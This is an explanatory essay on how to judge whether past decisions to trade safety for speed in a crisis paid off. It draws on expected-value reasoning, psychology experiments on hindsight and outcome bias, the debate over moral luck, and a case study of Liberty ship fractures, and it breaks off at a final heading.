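# Did trading safety for speed in a crisis pay off? How past cases have been judged

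## What counts as a trade that paid off

Governments facing a war, an epidemic or a rival's progress have often accepted extra risk to finish something sooner. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, ran steps in parallel that developers normally take in sequence, and the first American outside a clinical trial received a vaccine on December 14, 2020, less than a year into the pandemic. NASA, trying to keep up an ambitious flight schedule, launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986 and lost it and its crew of seven after seventy-three seconds. No shuttle flew again for thirty-two months, according to Logsdon's *Return to Flight*.

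People draw opposite lessons about haste from these two cases. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what it means for a risk to have "paid off".

A speed-for-safety trade is a decision to accept a higher chance or amount of harm in order to finish sooner. The definition is limited to decisions because people make small trades of this kind all the time. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organisations almost always balance the time and effort they spend preparing for a task against what they spend doing it, and that they are less thorough when output is the priority. In the cases that historians argue about, someone with authority knew, or could have known, that the faster course was more dangerous, and chose it to meet a deadline.

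### Four quantities and a missing comparison

A verdict on such a decision needs four quantities:

- Time gained: how much sooner the work finished than it would have on the slower, safer course.
- The value of that time: what it was worth to have the result during those extra weeks or months.
- Added harm: the deaths, injuries and damage that the slower course would have avoided. This includes late harm, such as cancers that appear decades after a dose of radiation.
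- Delay caused by failure: the time a project loses if the shortcut ends in an accident and work has to stop.

None of these can be measured from the historical record alone, because each is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the government had taken the slower, safer course. The actual delivery date is on record, but the date on which a more careful programme would have delivered is a guess. Shipyard work injures people at any pace, so only the injuries beyond those that would have happened at a slower pace count as a result of the trade. A careful programme can have accidents and stoppages too. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that studies regulation, similarly says that nobody can know a government rule's actual effects without comparing them with what would likely have happened without the rule.

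Evaluators prefer to compare against a control group, meaning people or places that did not receive the policy but resemble those that did. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, describes many ways to find or construct one. But a country fights a given war only once, and there is no matching country that went without the policy. For cases with no control group, the guidance offers methods that trace causes without measuring the effect precisely, and simulations that generate a "virtual" counterfactual, though it warns that the inputs and logic of such models often have flaws. Most verdicts on crisis decisions rest on one of these weaker methods or on a historian's judgement.

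### Other things called taking risks for speed

People also often use "trading safety for speed" to describe two other kinds of risk, but a success with either is poor evidence about trading away safety.

One kind of trade is financial. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), described a plan to start making vaccines at industrial scale well before trials had shown that they worked. If a candidate failed, the government would have paid for doses and perhaps factories that nobody could use. The department said this raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk". That may not have held for every part of the programme, but the distinction is sound, because throwing away a failed vaccine wastes money without endangering the lives of people who might have received it.

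The other is accepting an imperfect product. The International Churchill Society (2022) quotes the slogan of Robert Watson-Watt, who led early British work on radar: "Give them the third best to go on with". He thought the second best would come too late and the best would never come. A short-range radar set is an imperfect product, but using it does not necessarily put people in more danger than waiting for a better one, and may well put them in less.

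Concurrency, which means running design, testing and production at the same time, can involve any of these risks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost* cites the Minuteman I, an early American nuclear missile, as a case where concurrency left a weapon with less range than its planners wanted. That was a shortfall in the product, whereas putting the missile on alert with an untested firing circuit would have been a safety risk, even though the management charts might have looked the same. The categories can also overlap, because an imperfect product becomes a safety risk once people rely on it to do something it cannot do.

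### A worked example

Suppose a programme can finish 4 months sooner by skipping a set of tests, but skipping them carries a 25% chance of an accident that would delay it by 20 months. Suppose also that the tests would have prevented the accident. For now, the comparison covers only time, not casualties.

Three times in four, the programme finishes 4 months early. One time in four it finishes 16 months late, because it loses 20 months and had saved 4. The expected result is

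0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 16 = −1 month.

On average, then, the shortcut loses a month. The break-even accident probability, at which the shortcut neither saves nor loses time on average, is the time saved divided by the delay an accident would cause. Here it is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. If time is all that counts, a planner should run the tests if they estimate the risk is above 20% and skip them if it is lower.

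Negligence law uses a similar calculation. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo after its attendant had left it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) held that an owner is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the gravity of the injury. In the example, the tests take 4 months and the expected loss is 25% of 20 months, or 5 months, so Hand's rule would require them.

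The result depends heavily on the assumption that the tests would have prevented the accident. If a fully tested programme would still have a 10% chance of the same accident, skipping the tests adds only 15 percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 3 months against 4 months saved, so the shortcut comes out a month ahead, even though the accident rate of the fast course is the same as before. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses a related problem in medicine. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who can withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, since outside that range the result would not change what the doctor ought to do. Likewise, a safety test whose result could not change the decision to launch takes time without making the launch safer.

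### Before and after the outcome

With the original numbers, the shortcut was a bad bet, but it looks right afterwards in three runs out of four. An agency that made the same bet on three separate projects would have a 42% chance of getting through all three without an accident, and its staff might then understandably think they had good judgement.

An ex ante verdict judges a decision by what could be known when someone made it, and an ex post verdict judges it by how things turned out. Decision analysts mostly insist on ex ante verdicts. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for American transport officials, uses poker as an example. The right play is the one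 most likely to win, even if the odds are only 51%, and a good player will lose many hands despite playing correctly. Poker players call judging a play by the outcome of the hand "resulting". Experiments on hindsight bias and outcome bias have shown that people find this hard to avoid.

Some philosophers think the analysts' rule is too simple. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to pursue his art, unable to know whether he will become a great painter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, though not every success would. If so, justification depends partly on luck in how things turn out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls resultant luck. This view has some merit when the question is whether to be glad that a decision was made,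 or whether the person who made it owes anyone an apology. It is much less useful to an official deciding whether to skip the next set of tests, who can't yet know the outcome.

Even when a decision is judged by what was known at the time, the outcome should carry some weight because it is evidence about the odds. Suppose an outside reviewer thinks the shortcut's true risk of an accident was equally likely to be 5% or 25%. An accident should raise the reviewer's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 83%, while a clean run should raise confidence in the lower figure only to about 56%. A single success is therefore very weak evidence about whether a gamble was wise, weaker than a single failure. Neither outcome settles whether the planners could have known the true risk when they chose.

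### When a month is worth more than a month

In the example, every month was worth the same, which is rarely true in a crisis. Suppose there is a deadline, such as an enemy offensive or a winter wave of infection, on the day the careful programme would have finished. Having the result is worth 10 units for each month before the deadline and 1 unit for each month after it. The 4 months saved are then worth 40 units, and the 16 months lost are worth only 16. Skipping the tests has an expected gain of 26 units and remains worthwhile unless the probability of an accident reaches 71%.

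The opposite case gets less attention. If there is little need for the result until the careful programme would have delivered it, a month of delay does little harm early on but a lot later.

| When people need the result | Value of a month saved | Cost of a month lost | Expected result of skipping tests | Break-even accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally at all times | 1 | 1 | −1 | 20% |
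| Mostly before the careful finish date | 10 | 1 | +26 | 71% |
| Mostly after the careful finish date | 1 | 10 | −37 | 2% |

The tests, the accident and the 25% are the same in every row. So two people who agree on all the engineering can reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about when the danger was going to arrive.

In an epidemic, the benefit of acting sooner can be out of proportion to the time saved. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) modelled the effect of starting COVID-19 vaccination earlier. It estimated that in the United Kingdom a 30-day head start would have averted about 10,000 deaths by July 2021, and a 90-day head start about 48,000. Tripling the head start averted nearly five times as many deaths because British cases were already climbing fast that winter, and 30 days would have protected few people before the peak. By design, the model covers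 only the benefit of speed and excludes any harm from approving a less safe vaccine.

The value of saving time can also fall while a programme is under way, and a shortcut that made sense against an urgent threat can outlast the urgency if nobody reassesses it. As the Cold War was ending, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, argued in *Weapon Systems* (May 1990) that the changed security environment allowed the Pentagon to wait for better evidence that its weapons worked before committing to buy them.

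### Why the quantities do not simply add up

Counting everything in months made the arithmetic easy. Real cases trade months against deaths, and sometimes also involve a strategic advantage, such as having a weapon before a rival does. How many deaths a month is worth is a value judgement that facts alone can't settle. Analysts can choose a figure, and often should, but their choice can affect the answer more than anything else.

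*Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* reports modelling by Imperial College London of what would have happened if COVID-19 vaccines had been ready within 100 days. It values the lives saved at as much as $14.3 trillion, using a standard price for a year of life, and adds $1.4 trillion in lost productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. About nine tenths of the total therefore comes from the price put on life. Strategic advantage has no such standard price. A favourable total also does not show that the people injured by a shortcut were treated fairly, since they are often not the people who benefit from the earlier date. The National Academies count agreement with the decision-maker's values as part of what makes a decision good, alongside getting the facts right. This seems correct but leaves open whose values a government should use.

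### Four verdicts

With the exchange rate stated openly, a judge of a past case can reach one of four verdicts:

- The trade paid. The time gained was worth more than the added harm and the risk of delay.
- The goal was worth it, but the same speed was available at less harm.
- The shortcut was a pure loss: it added harm and gained no time or other benefit.
- No trade existed, because care and speed went together.

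A decision that did trade safety for speed can still fail to pay off, if the time it gained was worth less than the harm it caused. Showing this requires the same evidence as showing that a trade paid off, which is a comparison with the slower, safer course.

The verdict that the same speed was available at less harm requires a further comparison with a safer course that was just as fast, such as a rival programme or a later safety measure that turned out not to slow the work. This verdict usually applies to a whole programme, while pure loss applies to a single shortcut within it, so both can be true at once. A weapons plant might have been worth building in a hurry even though denying its workers respirators saved no time. Defenders of such a programme tend to point to its goal and critics to the lack of respirators, and these arguments may not contradict each other.

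The original worked example belongs under the last verdict. At a 25% chance of an accident, running the tests was safer and, on average, a month faster, so a manager who thought they had to choose between speed and safety was mistaken. Skipping the tests saves time on average only when the chance of an accident is below 20%, which is when someone has to ask whether the time saved is worth the harm.

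## Experiments on judging decisions when the outcome is known

Anyone reaching one of these verdicts has to estimate how risky the faster course looked at the time, almost always knowing whether the accident happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much this knowledge distorts judgement, and they separate two effects. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once people know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out.

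### Hindsight bias

The best-known experiment dates from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described a British campaign that began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who were few but fought well in their own mountains. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

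| Outcome | Average probability from students who read no outcome | Average probability from students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for 24 comparisons in all. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. On average, the probability rose by 10.8 percentage points and the odds roughly doubled. Knowing the result also changed which facts students thought relevant. Those who read that the British won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it fairly irrelevant.

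These shifts can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about colonial wars can learn from how one ended. In Fischhoff's example, a judge has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical campaigns. A Gurkha victory in a fifth should raise the judge's estimate of their chances above 50%.

Two follow-up experiments provide better evidence of error. Fischhoff told students the outcome, then asked some to answer as if they did not know it and others to guess the answers of students who did not. The two groups still overestimated the outcome's probability by 9.2 and 8.7 points compared with students who really did not know it, so trying to ignore the outcome had removed very little of its effect.

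Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what they predicted. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. For events they believed had occurred, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. This is a reason to trust a dated memo over a memoir as evidence of what planners expected.

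FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 study. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people. They found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered version of the same experiment, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, on 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and pooling all their comparisons gave only d = 0.12. The other failure is a 2024 work by Pinto, which resembles the Brazilian study so closely in design and wording that the two may report the same data.

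These figures can be compared by how often a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't, when both are picked at random. With no bias, the answer would be 50%. An effect of 0.60 implies about 66%, and an effect of 0.12 about 53%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) report a much broader average in *The hindsight bias*, which falls between the two. They combined 122 studies and found a mean correlation of r = .17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, or 60% on the same measure. They called the effect small and estimated that between 0% and 27% of people might decide differently because of it, depending on how familiar they were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received.

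### What a small bias does to a historian's verdict

A bias of this size matters mainly in close cases. In the earlier worked example, skipping the tests was worthwhile if the chance of an accident was below 20%. Suppose that knowing the result doubles the odds a reviewer gives it, as in Fischhoff's experiment, though later studies suggest the effect is probably smaller. After an accident, a reviewer who would have put the risk at 12% now puts it at about 21% and condemns the shortcut. If there was no accident, a reviewer who would have said 25% now says about 14% and approves of it. Reviewers who would have said 2% or 60% reach the same verdict either way.

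Consulting more historians doesn't solve the problem. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but everyone who knows how a war ended is likely to err in the same direction, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

None of these experiments measured bias in professional histories, however. The students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about a short passage, whereas a historian may spend years with the documents, including those in which people at the time expressed doubts. Long study might reduce the bias, but it might also make it worse. *Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that the bias is stronger when people can build a coherent causal story about what happened, which is much of a historian's job. There is also some evidence, from the dissertation *I knew it all along*, that writers with more hindsight bias produce more distorted accounts,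 and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's own bias. These findings are a good reason to check a history for hindsight bias, but they do not show how much to correct a published verdict.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias can occur even when the person judging a decision knows the odds. The standard example is a vignette by Baron and Hershey about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies. Readers show outcome bias if they accept the 8% figure but still think worse of the physician than if the man had lived. If the death makes them feel that the danger must have been obvious and the risk closer to 20%, they are showing hindsight bias.

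Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities of the outcomes so that any effect of the outcome on the ratings would be outcome bias. In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking. Successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions that failed. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but outcomes had affected their ratings too.

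The other experiments tested whether something else could explain this. The results were similar for a second set of medical cases and for gambles for money, where the students could not suspect that the decision-maker had private medical knowledge. People also rated a gambler's choice more highly when the option the gambler had turned down would have lost. A fourth experiment excluded ratings from people who thought outcomes ought to matter, and the bias remained.

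The fifth experiment is the most informative because the better decision had the worse outcome. A fellow student draws a card from a deck of unknown composition, where red wins $20, and then switches to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card meant the unknown deck probably held more red cards than black. The student who lost both times therefore chose better than the one who won both times. But after two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

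Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass vignette in a preregistered study of 692 people (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one version, whereas the students in the original study had rated every version.

| Who decided | Study | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
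| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effects in the replication were large (d = 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient) and much bigger than the typical hindsight effect, but they come from a single vignette. Baron and Hershey had chosen the 8% death rate to make the decision look difficult, and the outcome might matter less when the choice is more obvious. Neither study included people who did not learn the outcome, so the results can't show whether good outcomes raised ratings of the decision or bad outcomes lowered them.

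*Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) lists studies that found outcome bias in business, finance, public safety and the military. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to reproduce one well-known finding of outcome bias in ethical judgements.

*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) reports evidence that outcome bias does not work only by distorting people's sense of the odds. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, the researchers asked 282 people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and whether choosing London in 2005 had been a good decision. Those who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly, and perceived foreseeability did not appear to explain this link. The study is only correlational, and a general fondness for London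 could have raised both ratings. Still, good records of the original risk estimates may not be enough to cure both hindsight bias and outcome bias. A historian who finds a memo putting the risk at 8% may correct the estimate and go on blaming the planners for their bad luck.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from such events because managers count them as successes. In one of their experiments, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission's success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Dillon and Tinsley also argue that people who have experienced a near miss feel safer,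 even when the statistical risk has not changed.

This can move a reviewer's estimate of the risk in the wrong direction. The reviewer in the earlier example thought the risk of an accident was equally likely to be 5% or 25%. Suppose a dangerous fault leads to an accident half the time, and luck prevents one the other half. A near miss is then exactly as likely as an accident, whichever figure is right, so it should raise the reviewer's confidence in the higher risk just as much as an accident would. A reviewer who counts the near miss as a success becomes more confident in the lower risk instead.

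Later work by the same researchers suggests that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. But near misses don't always make people complacent. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which missed South Carolina. The researchers found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation when the second approached. These later near-miss experiments come from largely the same team, so they are not an independent replication. The basic warning is still sound, because a list that records only whether each project succeeded doesn't distinguish the lucky ones from the safe ones. Inquiries into spaceflight accidents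 have had to deal with this problem directly.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Calling all this a bias assumes that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 of the roughly 700 people in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues said that the outcome should be left out. The majority's view that it should count is more defensible than it may seem, though not for the vignette they were reading.

Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome helps a judge assess a decision only if the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, because the outcome is then a clue to what those things were. For example, an explosion makes it more likely that an engineer heard a worrying noise beforehand, even if the engineer never wrote it down. They think that relying on outcomes is especially reasonable when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This is often the case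 with secret wartime programmes, at least until the archives open.

How much weight the outcome deserves depends on how complete the records are. When only the result is known, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. As risk estimates, minutes and objections come to light, the judgment should rest on them instead. A historian who has a nearly complete file and still judges the decision more harshly because of its outcome is counting the same evidence twice. But it is hard to know when a file is complete, since the people who wrote it also chose what to leave out.

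Roese and Vohs distinguish between using hindsight to decide what to do next and using it to judge an earlier decision. In their example, a doctor misses a tumour on an early X-ray that looks normal, and a later X-ray shows the tumour clearly. The later image should guide the patient's treatment, but it can't show that the doctor ought to have seen the tumour on the first one. Similarly, an accident can be a good reason to change the next launch procedure without being a reason to call the last decision reckless.

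### Moral luck

On this account, a success can show that a gamble was justified but can't make it justified. Bernard Williams thought success sometimes could, and gave the example of an imagined Gauguin who left his family to paint. Thomas Nagel, in the essay *Moral Luck* (1979), thought the question exposed a real conflict in ordinary morality, which he did not claim to resolve. Most people accept that nobody should be blamed for what they could not control, yet they blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who swerves just as badly onto an empty pavement. Nagel also thought that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and harsher repression, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what it brought on their compatriots.

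The best argument for Williams's side is that some choices depend on a fact nobody can estimate beforehand, such as whether Gauguin had the talent to become a great painter. Williams also counted only some failures against the choice. If an injury on the way to Tahiti had stopped Gauguin from painting, the project would have gone untested. Only failing as a painter would have shown the choice to be wrong. This distinction is useful for crisis programmes. A weapon still unfinished when the enemy surrenders has failed for a reason outside the project, while one that explodes because of a skipped test has failed because of the gamble itself.

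Opponents reply that luck changes only what others can know about a person's fault, and the philosopher Norvin Richards argued along these lines in the 1980s. A death is vivid evidence of careless driving, while the driver on the empty street may deserve the same blame but escape it because nobody noticed. This is close to Baron and Hershey's position. It seems the better guide to government decisions, because officials can usually ask engineers to estimate the risk, whereas Gauguin could not get such an estimate of his talent. Williams also conceded that a successful Gauguin might still be unable to justify himself to the family he left. Even a government that won the war is in much the same position towards workers injured by its shortcut.

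### Remedies and their limits

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed Fischhoff's experiment, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

Considering alternatives has better support. Roese and Vohs report that encouraging people to think of other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. A historian could write out in detail how a rushed programme that succeeded might have failed, or how one that failed might have succeeded. But an alternative history such as "If they had run the test, the ship would have held" can also be a neat explanation of the loss, and neat explanations tend to strengthen the bias.

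Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues that reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. Rating the same decision under both outcomes may also help. Students did this in Baron and Hershey's first experiment and gave the two versions equal ratings 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The students were still biased on average, so the exercise removes at most part of the bias.

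The most direct remedy is to judge a decision using only the record from before the result. That requires keeping the result from reviewers, since Fischhoff's students could not ignore it when asked to. For an obscure decision inside a large programme, such as whether to skip one inspection, an editor could give reviewers the file up to the day of the decision and withhold the rest. This is impossible for the rush to build the atomic bomb or a COVID-19 vaccine, because every competent reviewer already knows how those efforts ended.

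## Production and casualty records: Liberty ships

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, slow cargo carriers of one standard design, during the Second World War. They built them very fast, and hundreds of the ships later cracked. Historians have only memos and memoirs for most wartime decisions, but officials recorded how many hours each Liberty ship took to build and which ones fractured, so researchers can measure at least part of the trade-off between speed and safety.

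### The shortage of ships

The United States entered the war in December 1941 with 1,375 ocean-going merchant ships. By July 1942 the fleet had shrunk to slightly under 1,300 because enemy attacks had destroyed more ships than the yards had added, according to the Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a Senate report on war production. The committee called merchant shipping the bottleneck in the whole plan of the war, since troops, munitions and supplies all had to cross an ocean. Bourneuf (1990) notes in *Workhorse of the Fleet* that the shortage also held up imports of ores such as bauxite, which disrupted other war industries.

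The government built yards and ships at the same time. The country had 10 yards that could build ocean-going vessels in 1937 and 40 by the end of 1941, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945). The Commission, which ordered the ships, adapted the design of an old British tramp steamer. It chose a piston steam engine because the Navy needed the turbines and diesels for warships, and the ship could make only 11 knots. This was a "third best" product in Watson-Watt's sense, although its low speed made it easier to torpedo and therefore less safe.

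### Prefabrication and welding

A yard's output depended on how many ways (the berths where workers assemble a hull before launching it) it had and how long each ship occupied one. Traditional yards riveted a ship together piece by piece on the ways. The Liberty yards welded large sections, some weighing 45 tons, in workshops and lifted them into place with cranes. *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that workers had assembled about 80% of a ship's steel before they laid its keel.

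People who had never built a ship could learn welding more easily than riveting. Welding also saved steel, because the plates did not have to overlap. The Truman Committee thought the yards could not have reached their output without welding. The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles took 273 days to build its first ship and 48 to build its last Liberty ship.

Officials knew they were giving up some durability for speed. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, wrote to inspectors and yards that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than the perfection required for full durability. The economist Peter Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, interprets the letter as an explicit direction to favour speed over safety. The Maritime Commission's production staff discussed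 the letter without objecting.

The letter is good evidence that the trade was deliberate, but Thompson's reading goes a little far. The letter concerns how long the ships would last, not whether they might break in two without warning. Bourneuf writes that the Liberty ships were originally expected to make a single trip, although many were still carrying cargo a decade after the war. Officials knowingly accepted rougher work, but nothing in the letter suggests that they knew how badly a welded hull could fail.

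Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders took to "slugging", filling a joint with unfused electrodes or lumps of iron and covering them with a thin surface weld. A court in Baltimore convicted one welder, a minor, of making defective war material. At Calship, Thompson reports, some unskilled welders sent skilled friends or relatives to take their qualifying tests.

### How a ship breaks in two

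Steel usually stretches before it breaks. Stress is far above average at the tip of a small crack, but the metal there usually stretches slightly, which blunts the tip and absorbs energy. Some steels barely stretch when cold, so the tip stays sharp. As the crack lengthens, the strained plate on either side relaxes and releases energy. If this is more energy than it takes to extend the crack, the crack keeps growing and can cross a ship almost instantly under an everyday load. Engineers call this brittle fracture. A notch is any crack, gap or sharp corner, and a steel is notch-sensitive if a notch easily starts a brittle fracture in it.

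Several conditions came together in the wartime ships:

- Steel: American ship steel had less manganese relative to its carbon than British steel and was more notch-sensitive, according to Sinclair (2008), in *US built merchant ship structural failures*, a summary of Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*.
- Cold: most failures happened at low temperatures, though a few batches of steel were so poor that they could crack in tropical waters.
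- Square hatch corners: if a wide plate with a round hole in it is pulled from both ends, the stress at the edge of the hole reaches three times the average. A sharp corner is worse. Designers had got away with square corners on riveted ships.
- A continuous hull: a crack in a riveted ship tends to stop at the edge of the plate. A welded hull is in effect a single sheet of steel, so a crack can run right round it.

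Haste comes in mainly through the welds, because a bad weld is one more notch.

The best-known failure was the tanker Schenectady, which broke at its dock in Portland, Oregon, on the night of 16 January 1943. The water was still and the air was about −3°C. People heard the crack a mile away. According to TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a welding research organisation, the fracture began at a defective weld where the ship's design concentrated stress. The calculated stress in the deck was 68 newtons per square millimetre, less than a third of what ordinary mild steel can usually bear before it bends permanently.

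The Schenectady was a T2 tanker, though it is often used as an example of a Liberty ship, and Thompson's draft calls it a Liberty tanker. The two designs failed in somewhat different ways. TWI reports that half of the fractures in T2s began in welds away from any weak point in the design, whereas Bourneuf names square hatch corners as a major source of trouble in the Liberty ships.

Investigators at first suspected the welding. The Schenectady's steel passed every standard test, and no laboratory reproduced the cracking until 1944. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, examined another wartime tanker, which broke in two in 1948. In a letter published with their report, the government's Ship Structure Committee wrote that when the yard bought the steel, the industry had not recognised notch sensitivity as an important factor in steel quality.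 Judged by what was known at the time, officials can therefore be held responsible for tolerating poor welds, but not fairly blamed for failing to order tougher steel.

### Counting the casualties

The Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation*, completed in July 1946, gives totals for welded merchant ships of all types, not only Liberty ships.

| Outcome | Ships | Share of the 4,694 ships |
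|---|---|---|
| Any reported fracture | about 970 | 21% |
| Complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom | 25 | 0.5% |
| Loss of the ship | 8 | 0.2% |

Four of the eight lost ships broke in two, and crews abandoned the other four after they fractured, according to the lecture notes *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*. Structural failures killed 26 people. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) uses these figures to argue that the ships were impressively safe. Cushing wrote for the blog of Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation that bears the shipbuilder's name, but the figures come from the Board. For Liberty ships alone, Thompson counts 103 with at least one class I fracture (one that sank or endangered the ship) and another 291 with a less serious class II fracture. Together, these ships make up about 15% of the fleet.

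Some sources give much larger numbers. According to two sets of university teaching materials, Roeder's *Failure of Materials* and the University of Western Australia's *Fracture*, 30% of the early Liberty ships had catastrophic fractures. This can't be right. Sinclair reports that investigators knew of 28 class I fractures in ships of all types by the end of April 1943. American yards had delivered 746 merchant ships in 1942 alone, so the rate was below 4%. Unreported cases might raise it somewhat, but not to 30%.

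Another common claim, that 200 Liberty ships were lost to fracture, conflicts with the count in Buck (1986), *Merchant Ship Attrition*, a study for the US Navy and Maritime Administration. Buck counts 272 Liberty cargo ships put out of action by all hazards, 217 of them by enemy action. The other 55 cover all marine hazards, including storms, groundings and collisions as well as fractures.

The official count of 26 deaths is probably too low and is best treated as a minimum. Sinclair says that the surveys of ships' masters missed some incidents. The riveted straps that yards later added to stop cracks also limited damage from bombs and other hits, which suggests that some ships without straps broke up sooner after an attack than they would have with them. Any resulting deaths would have been recorded as caused by the enemy. The count also excludes injuries in the shipyards.

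### Did the faster ships crack more?

The Board's totals show how often ships fractured, but not whether hurried ships fractured more than others. Thompson tested this with records of 306 standard Liberty ships from Calship, 63 of which fractured. He compared each ship's fracture record with its direct labour, the hours worked by the people who built it, excluding the yard's support staff. His model allowed for how long the ship served in the war, when the yard laid its keel, and whether that was before or after a set of compulsory design changes in spring 1943.

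Ships built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to crack. As direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 per ship, the predicted chance of at least one fracture in two and a half years of service rose from about zero to almost a third. The design changes cut that chance to about a tenth for a ship built in 350,000 hours. Thompson also found that a ship was about as likely to crack late in its service as early on. That fits brittle fracture, which depends on cold and rough seas, better than it fits ordinary wear.

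The link between labour hours and cracking remained when Thompson changed the form of the model, but it does not isolate the effect of haste. Labour hours fell partly because yards adopted automatic welding machines in late 1942, and early use of these machines weakened some critical joints. A careful yard with the same machines might have had some of the same problems. The model also covers only one yard and leaves out where each ship sailed, although ships in Soviet service, which often worked in colder waters, had more structural failures.

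These probabilities come from Thompson's 1997 draft, which concluded that new equipment, rougher work and other measurable changes explained almost all the productivity growth, leaving little to attribute to learning on the job. In the published version of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson says only that estimates of learning are sensitive to the data on equipment. He still finds that the yard achieved part of its productivity gain by sacrificing quality.

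### A sum in labour hours

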